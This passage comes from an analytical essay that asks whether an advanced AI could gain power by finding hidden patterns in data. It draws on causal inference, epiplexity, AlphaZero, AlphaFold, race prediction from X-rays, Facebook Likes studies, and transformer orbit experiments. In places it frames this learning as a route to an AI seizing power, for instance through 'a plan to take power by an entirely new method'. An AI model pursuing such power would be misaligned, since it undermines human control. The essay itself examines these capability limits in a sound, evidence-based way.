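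But those are patterns that people have already found and written down. A library can help only indirectly with patterns that people have missed. It may contain separate facts that nobody has put together, or an unexplained discrepancy like Mercury's. The number of such clues is hard to calculate, though researchers can get some idea by training models only on old texts and testing whether the models predict later discoveries.

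### Seeing and doing

Another advantage of a library over a webcam is that it contains reports of experiments. These matter because different causal structures can produce exactly the same observations. *Causal Bayes Nets and the Do-Operator*, an online tutorial, gives the example that people with yellow teeth get lung cancer more often. Yellow teeth might somehow cause cancer, or smoking might cause both.

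Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 have yellow teeth, and that 20 of them will get lung cancer, compared with 8 of the other 800. Yellow teeth might be the cause, raising the risk from 1% to 10%. Or smoking might raise the risk by the same amount, if the 200 people with yellow teeth are exactly the town's smokers. An observer who can see teeth and cancer but not smoking gets identical data in both cases, even from a million such towns. The observer could tell the cases apart only if a dentist whitened everyone's teeth, since that would lower the cancer rate if yellow teeth were the cause but leave it unchanged if smoking were.

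| | If yellow teeth cause cancer | If smoking causes both |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers among the 200 people with yellow teeth | 20 | 20 |
| Cancers among the 800 people with white teeth | 8 | 8 |
| Cancers in the whole town if a dentist whitens all teeth beforehand | 10 | 28 |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this distinction between seeing and doing. P(cancer | white teeth) is the probability of cancer among people who happen to have white teeth, and it is 1% whether teeth or smoking is the cause. P(cancer | do(white teeth)) is the probability after someone has made the teeth white. It is 1% if teeth are the cause and 2.8% if smoking is. Pearl (2001) explains that statistics predicts well as long as conditions stay the same, but predicting the effects of a treatment or a policy requires knowing how the data came about.

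In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2021), Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three layers: what an observer will see, what will happen if someone acts, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. They prove that data from one layer almost never settle the questions in the layers above. A system that plans has to predict the results of its actions, but as Leike notes, an agent gets no evidence about the results of actions it does not take.

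Observation alone can still reveal some causes if the observer makes a few assumptions. For example, burnt toast and a low battery can each set off a smoke alarm. Over the whole year, neither makes the other more likely. But on days when the alarm goes off and nobody has burnt toast, a low battery is much more likely. This pattern suggests that the alarm is an effect of the other two, because if it caused both, they would tend to occur together all year. The inference assumes that the lack of a connection over the year is not a coincidence. In the town with yellow teeth, a survey of smoking habits would also help, provided that some smokers had white teeth.

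A system that learns from human records can know a lot about causes without doing experiments itself. It can read the results of clinical trials, and it can see what happened when some countries changed a law and others did not. These records are less useful for predicting the effects of something nobody has tried, such as a plan to take power by an entirely new method.

### Rules that are too expensive to find

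Solomonoff's ideal predictor has unlimited time. It must consider every possible program, including some that run forever without producing anything, and no general method can identify those in advance. Brute-force search is hopeless even for very short programs. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, the length of a dozen typed characters, and a computer that tested a billion billion of them every second would take 40,000 years. Real learners have to take shortcuts, such as adjusting a network's weights a little at a time, and these work only when a partly right answer already predicts better than a wrong one.

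In 2022 someone tried a version of Yudkowsky's story by posting a file of unexplained binary data on the website LessWrong and giving readers two weeks to work out where it came from. According to *Alien message contest solution*, they needed two days. The program that generated the file repeatedly took numbers x and y from the front of a queue and added xy + 1, x − y and y − x to the back, shrinking any that grew too large. Readers first recognised the number format, then noticed relationships between the numbers, and finally found the whole rule.

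The organiser counted this as a point in favour of intelligence, then posted a sequel, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*. The new program was about as short as the old one, but it took nearly ten minutes to run on a laptop. The organiser expected nobody to solve it. In the earlier file, each number was a simple function of two previous numbers, so readers could find part of the rule and build on it. A rule of similar length can be far harder to find if readers can't work it out in parts.

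Cryptographers deliberately design rules that are hard to discover from their output. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random. The seed might have 256 bits and the output eight billion, or one gigabyte. The generator and the seed together give a very short description of the output, which Solomonoff's predictor would soon find. A real observer would have to search about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds unless a faster method existed. Cryptographers believe that none exists for good generators, although they can be wrong about particular schemes. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. A proof would also show that P does not equal NP, which means that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find.

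A program can also defeat any particular predictor that a computer can run, by working out the predictor's next guess and outputting the opposite. The resulting sequence follows a definite rule, but the predictor gets every symbol wrong. Leike uses a sequence of this kind to show that no predictor can learn everything. This method requires knowing how the predictor works and having more computing power than it does, so it would not help people much against a faster machine they did not understand.

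### Structure that computation creates

A rule can exist and still be out of reach, so Finzi and colleagues gave the observer a time limit when they defined epiplexity in January 2026. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the average number of bits needed to record the data with the program's help. For the program with the smallest total, the first term is the epiplexity and the second is the time-bounded entropy. Epiplexity measures the structure an observer can extract, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random.

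For example, suppose a 1,000-bit program leaves 50,000 bits of data to record, while a slower 6,000-bit program leaves 40,000. An observer with enough time to run either prefers the slower one, because its total is 46,000 bits instead of 51,000. The epiplexity for this observer is 6,000 bits, the length of the slower program. An observer who has time only for the faster program finds 1,000 bits of structure in the same data and sees the rest as noise.

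Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since a tiny program can assign every outcome the same probability. Finzi and colleagues prove that the same is true of pseudorandom data for any observer whose running time grows reasonably slowly with the size of the problem. In classical information theory, a gigabyte of data generated from a 256-bit seed contains only 256 bits of information, but to an observer with realistic computing power it looks like eight billion random bits with nothing to learn.

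The measure also helps with a puzzle about AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. According to the classical theory, a fixed procedure cannot add information to its input. Yet the rules and the learning algorithm are short, and the trained network contains megabytes of knowledge about openings and tactics. An observer with unlimited time would not need this knowledge, because it could calculate the consequences of every move. AlphaZero needs concepts that make the calculation unnecessary, because it cannot do it.

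Finzi and colleagues show the effect in rows of black and white cells, where a rule sets each cell's next colour based only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. They ran different rules for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produced a repeating pattern that the models learned almost at once. Under rule 30, the last row looked random and the models made no progress. Rule 54 produced small shapes that moved along the row and collided, and the models kept learning for a long time.

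The results with rule 54 also depended on computing power. Among models with too little to work through all 48 steps, those with more computing power learned more about the moving shapes. Above a certain budget, writing out the intermediate steps one by one worked better, and the epiplexity suddenly fell, probably because the models had found the simple underlying rule. A limited observer may therefore need richer concepts than an unlimited one. Natural selection is probably such a concept, since no one can predict how a species will evolve by calculating the motion of its atoms.

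A model can also learn things that the source of its data never had to work out. A mystery writer can choose the murderer first and invent the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer has to reason from the clues. To test this, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells under rule 30, so that the models had to infer them. The models succeeded when few cells were hidden, but each additional hidden cell roughly doubled the computing power required. This suggests that a model trained on human writing could outdo the writers at some kinds of inference, but that other kinds would require far too much computing power.

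Of the sets of data the team compared, ordinary web text contained the most learnable structure. In a large set of small AI-generated pictures made to resemble photographs, the models could find no pattern in more than 99% of the information, mostly because nobody can predict the exact value of each pixel. There is therefore far less to learn from three webcam frames of a falling apple than their 22 million bits suggest.

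Epiplexity is still a rough guide. Finzi and colleagues estimate it in two ways, and one typically gives a figure several times higher than the other. Epiplexity also doesn't measure how useful the structure is for any particular task. In their chess experiments, models learned more structure when each record gave the final position before the moves. These models were then better at judging who was winning, but no better at chess puzzles.

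These results suggest that a system could learn a lot by thinking harder about data it already has. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) argues that in physics, transforming a set of measurements can reveal structure that a limited observer would otherwise miss, even though it adds no information in the classical sense. The gains should be largest in mathematics and software, where people already know the rules.

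Outside games like chess, the system also has to find out which rules apply. AlphaZero needed no outside data because the rules of chess determine everything about the game. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) explains that a simulator of financial crises can train a risk model in a similar way, because the model is given only the simulated events and has to discover how they unfold. But what it learns will hold for real markets only to the extent that the simulator resembles them. titotal made a similar point with the two pictures at the start of the post, one of an apple and one of some grass. Readers were supposed to imagine a superintelligence deducing general relativity from them, but both were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

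## What narrow systems have found that people missed

Theory shows that data can hold more structure than people have found in it, but not how often this happens in practice. Narrow systems provide some evidence, because researchers have often compared them directly with human experts. The best-known cases involve board games, proteins, medical images and Facebook profiles.

### Chess and Go

In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Its 37th move in the second game astonished Lee and the commentators, and people still describe it as one that only a machine would have thought of. Sotala attributes much of AlphaGo's success to learning which arrangements of stones tend to lead to a win.

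A program might make a surprising move because it calculated further ahead than people can, not because it found a new pattern. Older chess programs relied largely on such calculation, combining human knowledge with an enormous search. AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so its network might contain ideas that no person had thought of. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to find some of these ideas and teach them to people.

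AlphaZero's network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers. Researchers searched for combinations of these numbers that went with particular plans. They kept a combination only if it contained something missing from human games and another AI system could learn the idea from examples. They then made puzzles from positions that illustrated each idea.

Four grandmasters tried some of the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's moves and analysis, and then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. All four improved, one from 0% to 42% and another only from 38% to 44%. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. The study was small, the puzzles varied in difficulty, and there was no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's analysis. An answer counted as correct if it matched the move AlphaZero chose.

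In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near the enemy king, which made a queen sacrifice possible a few moves later. The grandmaster had missed the idea but called it "clever" after seeing the analysis.

Schut and colleagues suspect that people miss such moves because of their training. Players learn early to bring the king to safety and not to give up a queen for lesser pieces, and these principles affect which plans they consider. AlphaZero never learned them, so it had a different inductive bias. People had overlooked usable patterns in a game they had studied for centuries, but they could understand at least some once they saw examples.

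### The shapes of proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds into a shape, and what it does depends largely on that shape. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold learned to predict shapes from the many that biologists had already worked out. It also uses evidence from evolution. If two distant parts of the chain touch when the protein is folded, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing versions of the protein from many species gives hints about which parts touch. Biologists already knew this, but AlphaFold was much better at combining thousands of weak hints into a shape.

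AlphaFold 3 can also predict how a protein binds to a small molecule, such as a drug. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports an 80.5% success rate on one standard test, where success means placing the molecule within 0.2 nanometres of its true position. The rate rises to 93.2% if the system is given the protein pocket that the molecule fits into. But some of the test cases may have been too similar to the training data.

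It is unclear how much physics such models have learned. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested AlphaFold 3 and similar models by altering proteins and small molecules in chemically plausible ways. A model that had learned the forces involved should change its prediction when an alteration removes whatever was holding the molecule in place. The models' predictions often departed from what physics would suggest. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that current models' accuracy depends strongly on how closely a new case resembles their training data, whichever measure of success is used.

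Proteins that can switch between two shapes provide another test. AlphaFold has predicted both shapes of some of these proteins, but *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) attributes the successes to memorised training examples. On proteins outside the training data, AlphaFold succeeded in only one of seven cases. It sometimes predicted shapes that contradicted strong evolutionary evidence in its input, as if it were reproducing a memorised shape.

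The predictions can still be useful despite these failures. According to *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, researchers have searched for new molecules that bind to a protein using either AlphaFold 2's predicted shape or one found by experiment. The predicted shapes led to about as many good candidates as the experimental ones, although they had done worse in earlier tests on known molecules. Still, nobody has been able to extract a short set of rules for folding from AlphaFold, and the patterns it uses seem to hold best for cases similar to those it was trained on.

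### Race in X-rays

Radiologists generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that standard neural networks could. They trained the networks on chest X-rays labelled with each patient's race from hospital records, using three collections that each covered more than 50,000 patients. They treated race as a social category that patients report, not a biological one.

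The team measured success by the AUC, which is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen Black patient a higher score for "Black" than a randomly chosen patient of another race. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. On X-rays from a collection that the network had not trained on, the AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99.

Gichoya and colleagues then tried to find out what the networks were using to predict the patients' race. They tested whether other facts about the patients could predict race, and whether the networks still worked when some of the information in the images was missing.

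| Information available | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Chest X-ray without the brightest areas, such as dense bone | 0.94–0.96 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build, with no image | 0.64–0.65 |
| Disease labels only | 0.61 at most |
| Body-mass index only | 0.55 at most |
| Average brightness of different tissues | 0.50 |

No single part of the image was essential either. In most cases, one ninth of the picture worked almost as well as the whole. The networks also did well on images filtered to leave only fine detail, though the radiologists on the team could not recognise these as X-rays. Disease may have played a part, since the AUC was only 0.75 after training on data in which diseases were equally common in each group. But the team could not identify any feature that explained this unforeseen ability.

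Later researchers have found part of the explanation. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues reduced each x-ray to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey. Most of their models still had an AUC between 0.6 and 0.7, and the best reached 0.77. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the predictions depend partly on how hospitals take and process the images, which can differ between groups of patients. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that models predict race largely from such non-biological differences.

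*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (Duffy, Clarke and colleagues, 2022) used ultrasound videos of the heart to show how an indirect cue can produce this result. The team's networks predicted patients' sex well, with an AUC of 0.85 at a second hospital, but race much less well, at 0.63 to 0.71. The team then correlated race with sex in the training data, to the point where all the white patients were men and all the others were women. As the correlation grew stronger, the AUC for race rose towards 0.84, because the networks could use sex to predict race.

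The X-ray machine's settings probably do not explain the whole pattern, though. Burns and colleagues also trained networks on full images from a single model of machine with the same voltage and exposure, and the AUC was still 0.99. Gichoya and colleagues' results likewise held up within single hospitals. Some of the pattern therefore remains unexplained, and it is hard to say how much of it comes from patients' bodies and how much from the circumstances in which hospitals examined them.

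### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

An unexplained pattern can be harmful if people trust it for the wrong reason. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes networks that were meant to detect COVID-19 in chest images but had learned to recognise which institution the images came from. Zech and colleagues had found the same problem in networks for detecting pneumonia.

This can happen if, for example, two hospitals each supply 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia appears in 400 from the first, which treats sicker patients, but only 50 from the second. A network that recognises the hospital from a label in the corner, and gives every image from the first hospital a higher score, has an AUC of about 0.75 without using any information about the lungs. Within either hospital its AUC is 0.5, no better than guessing. Its developers would not notice the problem if they tested it only on more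 images from the same two hospitals.

The cue can also be something doctors would expect to see in an X-ray. Hospitals usually X-ray patients from behind if they are well enough to stand, and often from the front if they are in bed. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* analyzed 112,104 chest X-rays and found that images taken from the front had more than three times the odds of being labelled with consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. Some of the difference may come from how the images look, and some may arise because sicker patients are more likely to be in bed. Either way, a network could improve its score by detecting the angle.

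These networks used the hospital as a cue because it did predict the disease in their data, and training rewards any feature that helps prediction. But the pattern holds only while the same hospitals send the same kinds of patients. It is also no guide to action, since moving a patient to the second hospital would not cure pneumonia. A learner that is better at finding patterns will also be better at finding ones like this. More varied data and tests at new hospitals can expose some of them, but a cue that most hospitals share could pass those tests too.

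### What Facebook Likes reveal

Patterns in human behaviour are more relevant to power than patterns in X-rays. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) used the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers to predict traits that the volunteers had reported or that tests had measured. A Like was a public sign of approval for a page about, say, a band or a film, and each volunteer had 170 on average. The researchers reduced each person's Likes to at most 100 numbers, then used standard statistical formulas to make the predictions.

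The model distinguished Black from white Americans with an AUC of 0.95, men from women with 0.93, and Democrats from Republicans with 0.85. It distinguished gay from straight men with an AUC of 0.88, even though fewer than 5% of the users labelled as gay had liked an explicitly gay page. Its lowest AUC was 0.60, for predicting whether a person's parents had stayed together until that person was 21.

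News reports often wrongly presented such figures as the percentage of people the model classified correctly. Among users whose religion was known, 90% were Christian and 10% Muslim. Answering "Christian" every time would be right for 90% of them but would have an AUC of only 0.5, while the model's was 0.82.

The difference matters most for rare traits. Only 43 in every 1,000 of the men counted as gay. A model with an AUC of 0.88 might flag 80% of gay men and 20% of straight men, which is about 34 gay men and 191 straight men per 1,000. About 85% of the men it flagged would be straight. Such a model could not reliably tell whether a particular man was gay, but it could still be useful to an advertiser, or to a government willing to harm innocent people.

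Some of the patterns made obvious sense, such as the link between liking Barack Obama and being a Democrat, but others were harder to explain. Liking a page about curly fries was one of the best predictors of a high score on an intelligence test, and Kosinski and colleagues could offer no obvious connection. Perhaps a few clever people liked the page early on and it spread among their friends. It may also have been partly a coincidence, because the researchers had test scores for only 1,350 volunteers and were looking at more than 55,000 Likes. They always tested their model on people whose data they had not used to fit it, which guards against coincidence in the overall accuracy but not in a list of the most striking examples.

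For intelligence, the correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.39, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This accounts for about 15% of the variation between people. Personality was about equally hard to predict. The correlation was 0.43 for openness to experience, the easiest trait to predict. However, when people took the same questionnaire twice, the correlation between their two scores was only 0.50.

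Later studies have broadly confirmed that the signal exists. *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015) reports that predictions from Likes correlated at 0.56 with people's own answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 0.49 for their Facebook friends' judgments. Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and posts with a correlation of up to 0.43. But meta-analyses have found weaker correlations than the best single studies. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites one that put the correlations for the five main personality traits between 0.29 and 0.40, and another that found an average of about 0.3.

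The Likes study used old statistical methods that any competent analyst could have applied to the same data. People had previously lacked a record of millions of small choices and a computer to process it. The study supports the idea that large collections of data contain patterns nobody has looked for, but it provides little evidence about whether there are patterns that people could not find if they looked.

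### Where narrow systems do well

All these systems had plenty of data. AlphaZero produced its own by playing millions of games, and the others used records people had built up over years. Each system also had a clear score to improve, such as winning a game or matching a shape found by experiment. The relationships they learned stayed the same for long enough to be useful, since the rules of chess and the physics of proteins do not change. AI weather models have similar advantages, because forecasters have decades of records and find out the next day whether a forecast was right.

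Human experts need much the same conditions. Sotala cites Klein and fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who normally disagreed about how far to trust experts' intuition. They agreed that it can be reliable if cues are stably related to outcomes and the expert has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess masters and livestock judges tend to be good at their jobs, while stockbrokers and clinical psychologists often predict little better than novices.

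But a field's predictability also depends on who is trying to predict it. Sotala points out that weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists had better theories and measurements. Likes may have made personality somewhat more predictable in the same way. A machine could therefore succeed in some fields where human experts now fail, if the relevant cues exist and someone can record them.

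Facebook Likes meet the stability condition less well than chess or proteins do. Pages go out of fashion, and people who know someone is watching their Likes can change them. The hospital networks show that a clear score isn't enough if it rewards the wrong thing. They had plenty of data and scored well, and nobody had reason to doubt them until the hospital changed.

These conditions make it risky to generalise from the successes. Researchers chose chess and protein folding partly because they expected machine learning to work there, and systems that find nothing in other data rarely get news coverage. The successes therefore show that experts can miss important patterns, but not how common such patterns are in politics or war, where there are fewer comparable cases and feedback is slow.

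### From narrow systems to general ones

Critics of the idea that an AI could gain unexpected power by finding patterns can point out that none of these systems gained any wider ability from its success. AlphaZero plays chess far better than any person, but its chess training gave it no skill in business or military strategy. It did not even help with other board games, since DeepMind trained a separate network from scratch for each one. The lack of any such sign so far seems to count against the premise that finding deep patterns in one domain naturally leads to success in others.

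However, AlphaZero could not have shown wider ability. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a list of moves and an estimate of who will win. It was never trained on sentences or maps, and it has no way to output an idea about business. General systems train on text about nearly every subject people write about, so they can at least connect facts from different fields. AlphaZero's narrowness comes mainly from its design, so it is only weak evidence about general systems.

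Tests within a single domain are fairer, because the system has the right kind of input and could succeed if it had learned something general enough. Results on these tests are mixed. The networks that recognised race in X-rays worked nearly as well on a new collection of images, but the pneumonia networks had learned something that was no use elsewhere, and AlphaFold did much worse on fold-switching proteins it had not seen. So a narrow system can be extremely accurate on familiar cases without having learned a rule that works on unfamiliar ones. General systems learn by broadly similar methods and could have the same weakness, though their more varied training data rule out some accidental cues that would work in a narrower collection.

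The task a network is trained for also affects which patterns it picks up, and it may learn little of a pattern that it could easily learn if trained to. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, trained a network to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, then tested how well race could be predicted from its internal numbers. The AUC was about 0.64, far below that of networks trained to recognise race directly. When they cropped the images to the area around the lungs, the AUC at a second hospital fell from 0.62 to 0.59, and the diagnoses were almost as accurate as before.

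There are signs that broader training makes this less true. Sutariya and Petersen cite work by Glocker and colleagues on a foundation model, which is trained broadly so that others can adapt it to many tasks. Glocker and colleagues found that differences between racial groups were more pronounced inside this model than inside a network trained for a single disease. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that a foundation model contained much more information about patients' race and other characteristics than radiologists could get from the same X-rays. The model also missed disease more often in some groups, including Black and female patients, though this does not prove that it used race to make its diagnoses. These findings mean that a general model can pick up patterns that its developers never asked for and that experts cannot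 see.

Narrow systems are good evidence that people miss useful patterns in data, which is a premise of the moderate version of the argument. People had overlooked such patterns even in chess, which they had studied intensively, and they still cannot fully explain what some networks detect in an X-ray. These systems are not evidence for the strong version, in which a machine learns nearly everything from very little data. AlphaZero needed millions of games to master chess, even though the board has only 64 squares and it already knew the rules.

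## Whether learned predictions turn into laws that carry over

To gain wide power from patterns, a machine needs ones that, like laws of nature, still work when circumstances change. The patterns that narrow systems find often don't. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus. His rule predicts where Mars will be next year, but not the tides or the flight of a cannonball. Isaac Newton's laws of motion and gravitation explain the ellipses, the tides and the cannonball's flight.

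Learning systems can evidently find predictive patterns in data, as Kepler did for the planets. The premise that what they learn carries over to new problems requires them to do at least some of what Newton did, which was to find general laws that explain such patterns. Researchers have tested this literally.

### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems, each with up to ten planets moving around a star according to Newton's laws. They trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the planets' next positions from earlier ones recorded at regular intervals. The network had 109 million weights. They turned each coordinate into a token, much like a word, by dividing the map into 7,000 strips in each direction, each about two million kilometres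 wide.

The network's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in solar systems outside its training data. Even a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was roughly a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet would stay where it was.

Accurate orbit predictions can't show whether the network had found Newton's laws, since Kepler's ellipses would predict the orbits too. The researchers therefore tested how the network learned new tasks from a small amount of data. In Newton's theory, what a solar system does next depends only on its state, meaning the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of its bodies. The researchers created 100 tasks, each requiring a different weighted sum of the numbers in the state, and trained the network a little further on 100 examples of each. They then compared its answers on new orbits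 with those of a simple model that was given the state directly.

A network that used Newtonian mechanics would have given similar answers for systems in similar states. This one often gave different answers for systems in nearly the same state, and similar answers for systems in very different ones. Vafa and colleagues call the method an inductive bias probe because it shows which rules a network tends to follow when the data fit more than one.

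They also trained the network to predict the force of gravity, using examples of the correct force, and then ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's predictions. They did this for five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which would make gravity depend on one of the two masses and not on distance. When the predictions came instead from a simple method with access to the true state, the same search found Newton's law all five times, so the search program was capable of finding it.

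The team wondered whether the problem was that a star is so much heavier than its planets, so they trained another network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses. In the resulting formula, gravity fades exponentially with distance, which is also wrong.

### What an Othello network knows about the board

Vafa and colleagues found the same problem in two much simpler worlds. In one, a piece moves left or right along a row of squares, or stays put, and the network is given only the list of moves. With five squares, every network they trained always predicted a legal next move. But as the number of squares grew, the networks' learning on new tasks depended less on where the piece actually was. Transformers did worst of the five kinds of network they tested.

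The other world was the board game Othello. A transformer trained on 20 million games ranked a legal move first 99.9% of the time. The probe then measured how often it treated two sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board, on a scale where 1 means always and 0 means no better than chance. The trained transformer scored 0.70, while an identical one with no training on Othello scored 0.71. Some other kinds of network improved a lot with training, but none of them scored above 0.70.

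The networks seem to have learned which moves are legal more than which pieces are where. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the networks tended to treat such boards as the same. When the researchers trained the networks to draw the board, the drawings often got pieces wrong, yet the wrong board frequently allowed the right set of moves. The original training had rewarded the networks only for predicting moves, so it did little to make them track anything else.

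What the transformer had learned from predicting moves still carried over to related questions, even though its picture of the board was unreliable. The researchers tested the transformer on which side had more pieces, a question that had played no part in its original training. After some practice it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the transformer that had not seen the games. On a question about the pieces along the edges, the figures were 99.6% and 96.7%. The study is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without learning a law, but much weaker evidence that nothing carries over without one.

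### From ellipses to forces

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford argued in *From Kepler to Newton* that the strips were partly to blame for the failure with gravity. The network had started with 7,000 unrelated symbols for each direction, so it had to learn from the data that strip 3,000 lies next to strip 3,001. When Liu and colleagues examined the trained network, they found that it had learned this only roughly, and a circular orbit appeared inside it as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, so a network that represents distances this imprecisely is unlikely to discover the law.

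They gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers, but small errors then built up because the network used each predicted position as part of the input for the next prediction. Eventually, the predicted orbit sent the planet into the sun or off to infinity. To prevent this, the team added random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With both changes, it predicted orbits better than the best version that used strips, whatever the amount of training data.

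The team then checked which physical quantities they could calculate as a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers. When the network received 100 past positions, these sums accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions but only about 90% of the variation in the force. The network had learned to predict orbits as Kepler did, using the shape of the ellipse. When it received only the latest two positions, the sums accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the force and about 90% of the variation in the ellipse's dimensions.

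Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work. Suppose a body moving along a line is at 10 and then, a moment later, at 13. Without any force it would be at 16 next. If it turns up at 15.8, something has pulled it back by 0.2. For short time steps of length Δt, the general rule is

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)².

A network given the last two positions has everything in this formula except the acceleration, which is the force divided by the mass. To predict well, it has to compute the acceleration. It can't fit an ellipse instead, because two points are too few to determine one.

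### Whether the researchers built in the answer

One could object that Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew Newton's mechanics. An astronomer in 1650 would have had no such reason. The network with 100 positions also made more accurate long-range predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A machine that tried every setting and kept the best predictor would therefore have kept the network that fitted Kepler's ellipses and discarded the one that learned Newton's mechanics.

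The problem was also easier than the original one. Liu and colleagues used the same strength of attraction for every orbit, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In Vafa and colleagues' simulations, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest. A network can't work out how strongly an unfamiliar star pulls from two positions, so it would need at least a third. The researchers also didn't ask the Stanford network to state a law. They found the force inside it because they knew what to look for, a limitation they acknowledge.

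The Stanford team, however, built in far less than some of their predecessors. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2023 project by Lemos and others in which a network recovered Newton's law of gravitation from orbits, but Lemos's team had designed Newton's laws of motion into it. The Stanford team assumed that nearby points are similar, that small errors shouldn't matter much, and that what happens next depends on how things are now rather than on their whole history. These assumptions would suit most of physics, including sound, heat and electricity, and a machine that knew nothing about gravity could sensibly try them on any new data.

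A machine would still need a reason to prefer the force to the ellipse. Testing both on unfamiliar cases could provide one. A comet that passes the sun once and never returns follows an open curve, so a network that can only continue ellipses should fail on it, while one that computes forces might not. Liu and colleagues expect force-based networks to do better on cases far outside the training data, though they call this speculation. Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the original orbit study, has suggested judging AI theories by how simple they are and how much they explain, as well as by their accuracy. Either approach could lead a machine from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces, but training on prediction alone seems to stop at the ellipses.

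### Why text carries over further than orbits

The network's narrow training data may have been part of the problem. A few lines of code can generate any number of orbits, so twenty billion tokens of them contain much less variety than the same amount of text. Measurements of epiplexity, the amount of learnable structure in data, are consistent with this. Text has more of it than images do, and Finzi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why training on text carries over to more tasks.

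The idea is that a network has to build procedures to predict structured data and can reuse them later. For example, the concept of force comes up in lecture notes, bridge designs and reports on car crashes. A network that has to predict all of these can do so much more efficiently by learning one general concept. The orbit network was trained only on orbits, so it could do well by just continuing a curve. But Finzi and colleagues' chess experiments showed that learning more structure doesn't always help with a new task.

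Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models that were among the best in mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet in each of five solar systems, along with an unexplained number for ten of the positions, and asked it to fill in the rest. The numbers were the strength of gravity. Within one solar system the masses don't change, so the right rule was a constant divided by the square of the distance from the sun. The models' answers were mostly poor. They didn't recognise the inverse-square law in the numbers, although it must have appeared many times in their training data.

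That trial was small, and the models it tested are now old. Later models answer physics questions very well. In 2026, researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-marked six widely used physics tests because they suspected that many of the questions were faulty. Of 250 answers that had been marked wrong, only 12 contained a real mistake in physics, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). Correcting the tests raised the top models' scores, some of which had been as low as 30%, to as much as 94%. But these questions cover physics that people have already worked out. A model can answer them by applying laws it has read about, and it would need a different ability to come up with a new law.

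### The argument that language models cannot jump

*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that language models lack this ability. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks they have mastered induction and are quickly getting better at deduction (working out what follows from given assumptions), but lack abduction. The paper uses Einstein's discovery of general relativity to show why abduction matters.

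When Einstein began work on general relativity in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity had only one known failure, Mercury's orbit. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost none to reduce, and it could have accounted for the orbit as Le Verrier did, by assuming an unseen planet. Most of the evidence for general relativity, such as the bending of starlight, came after the theory.

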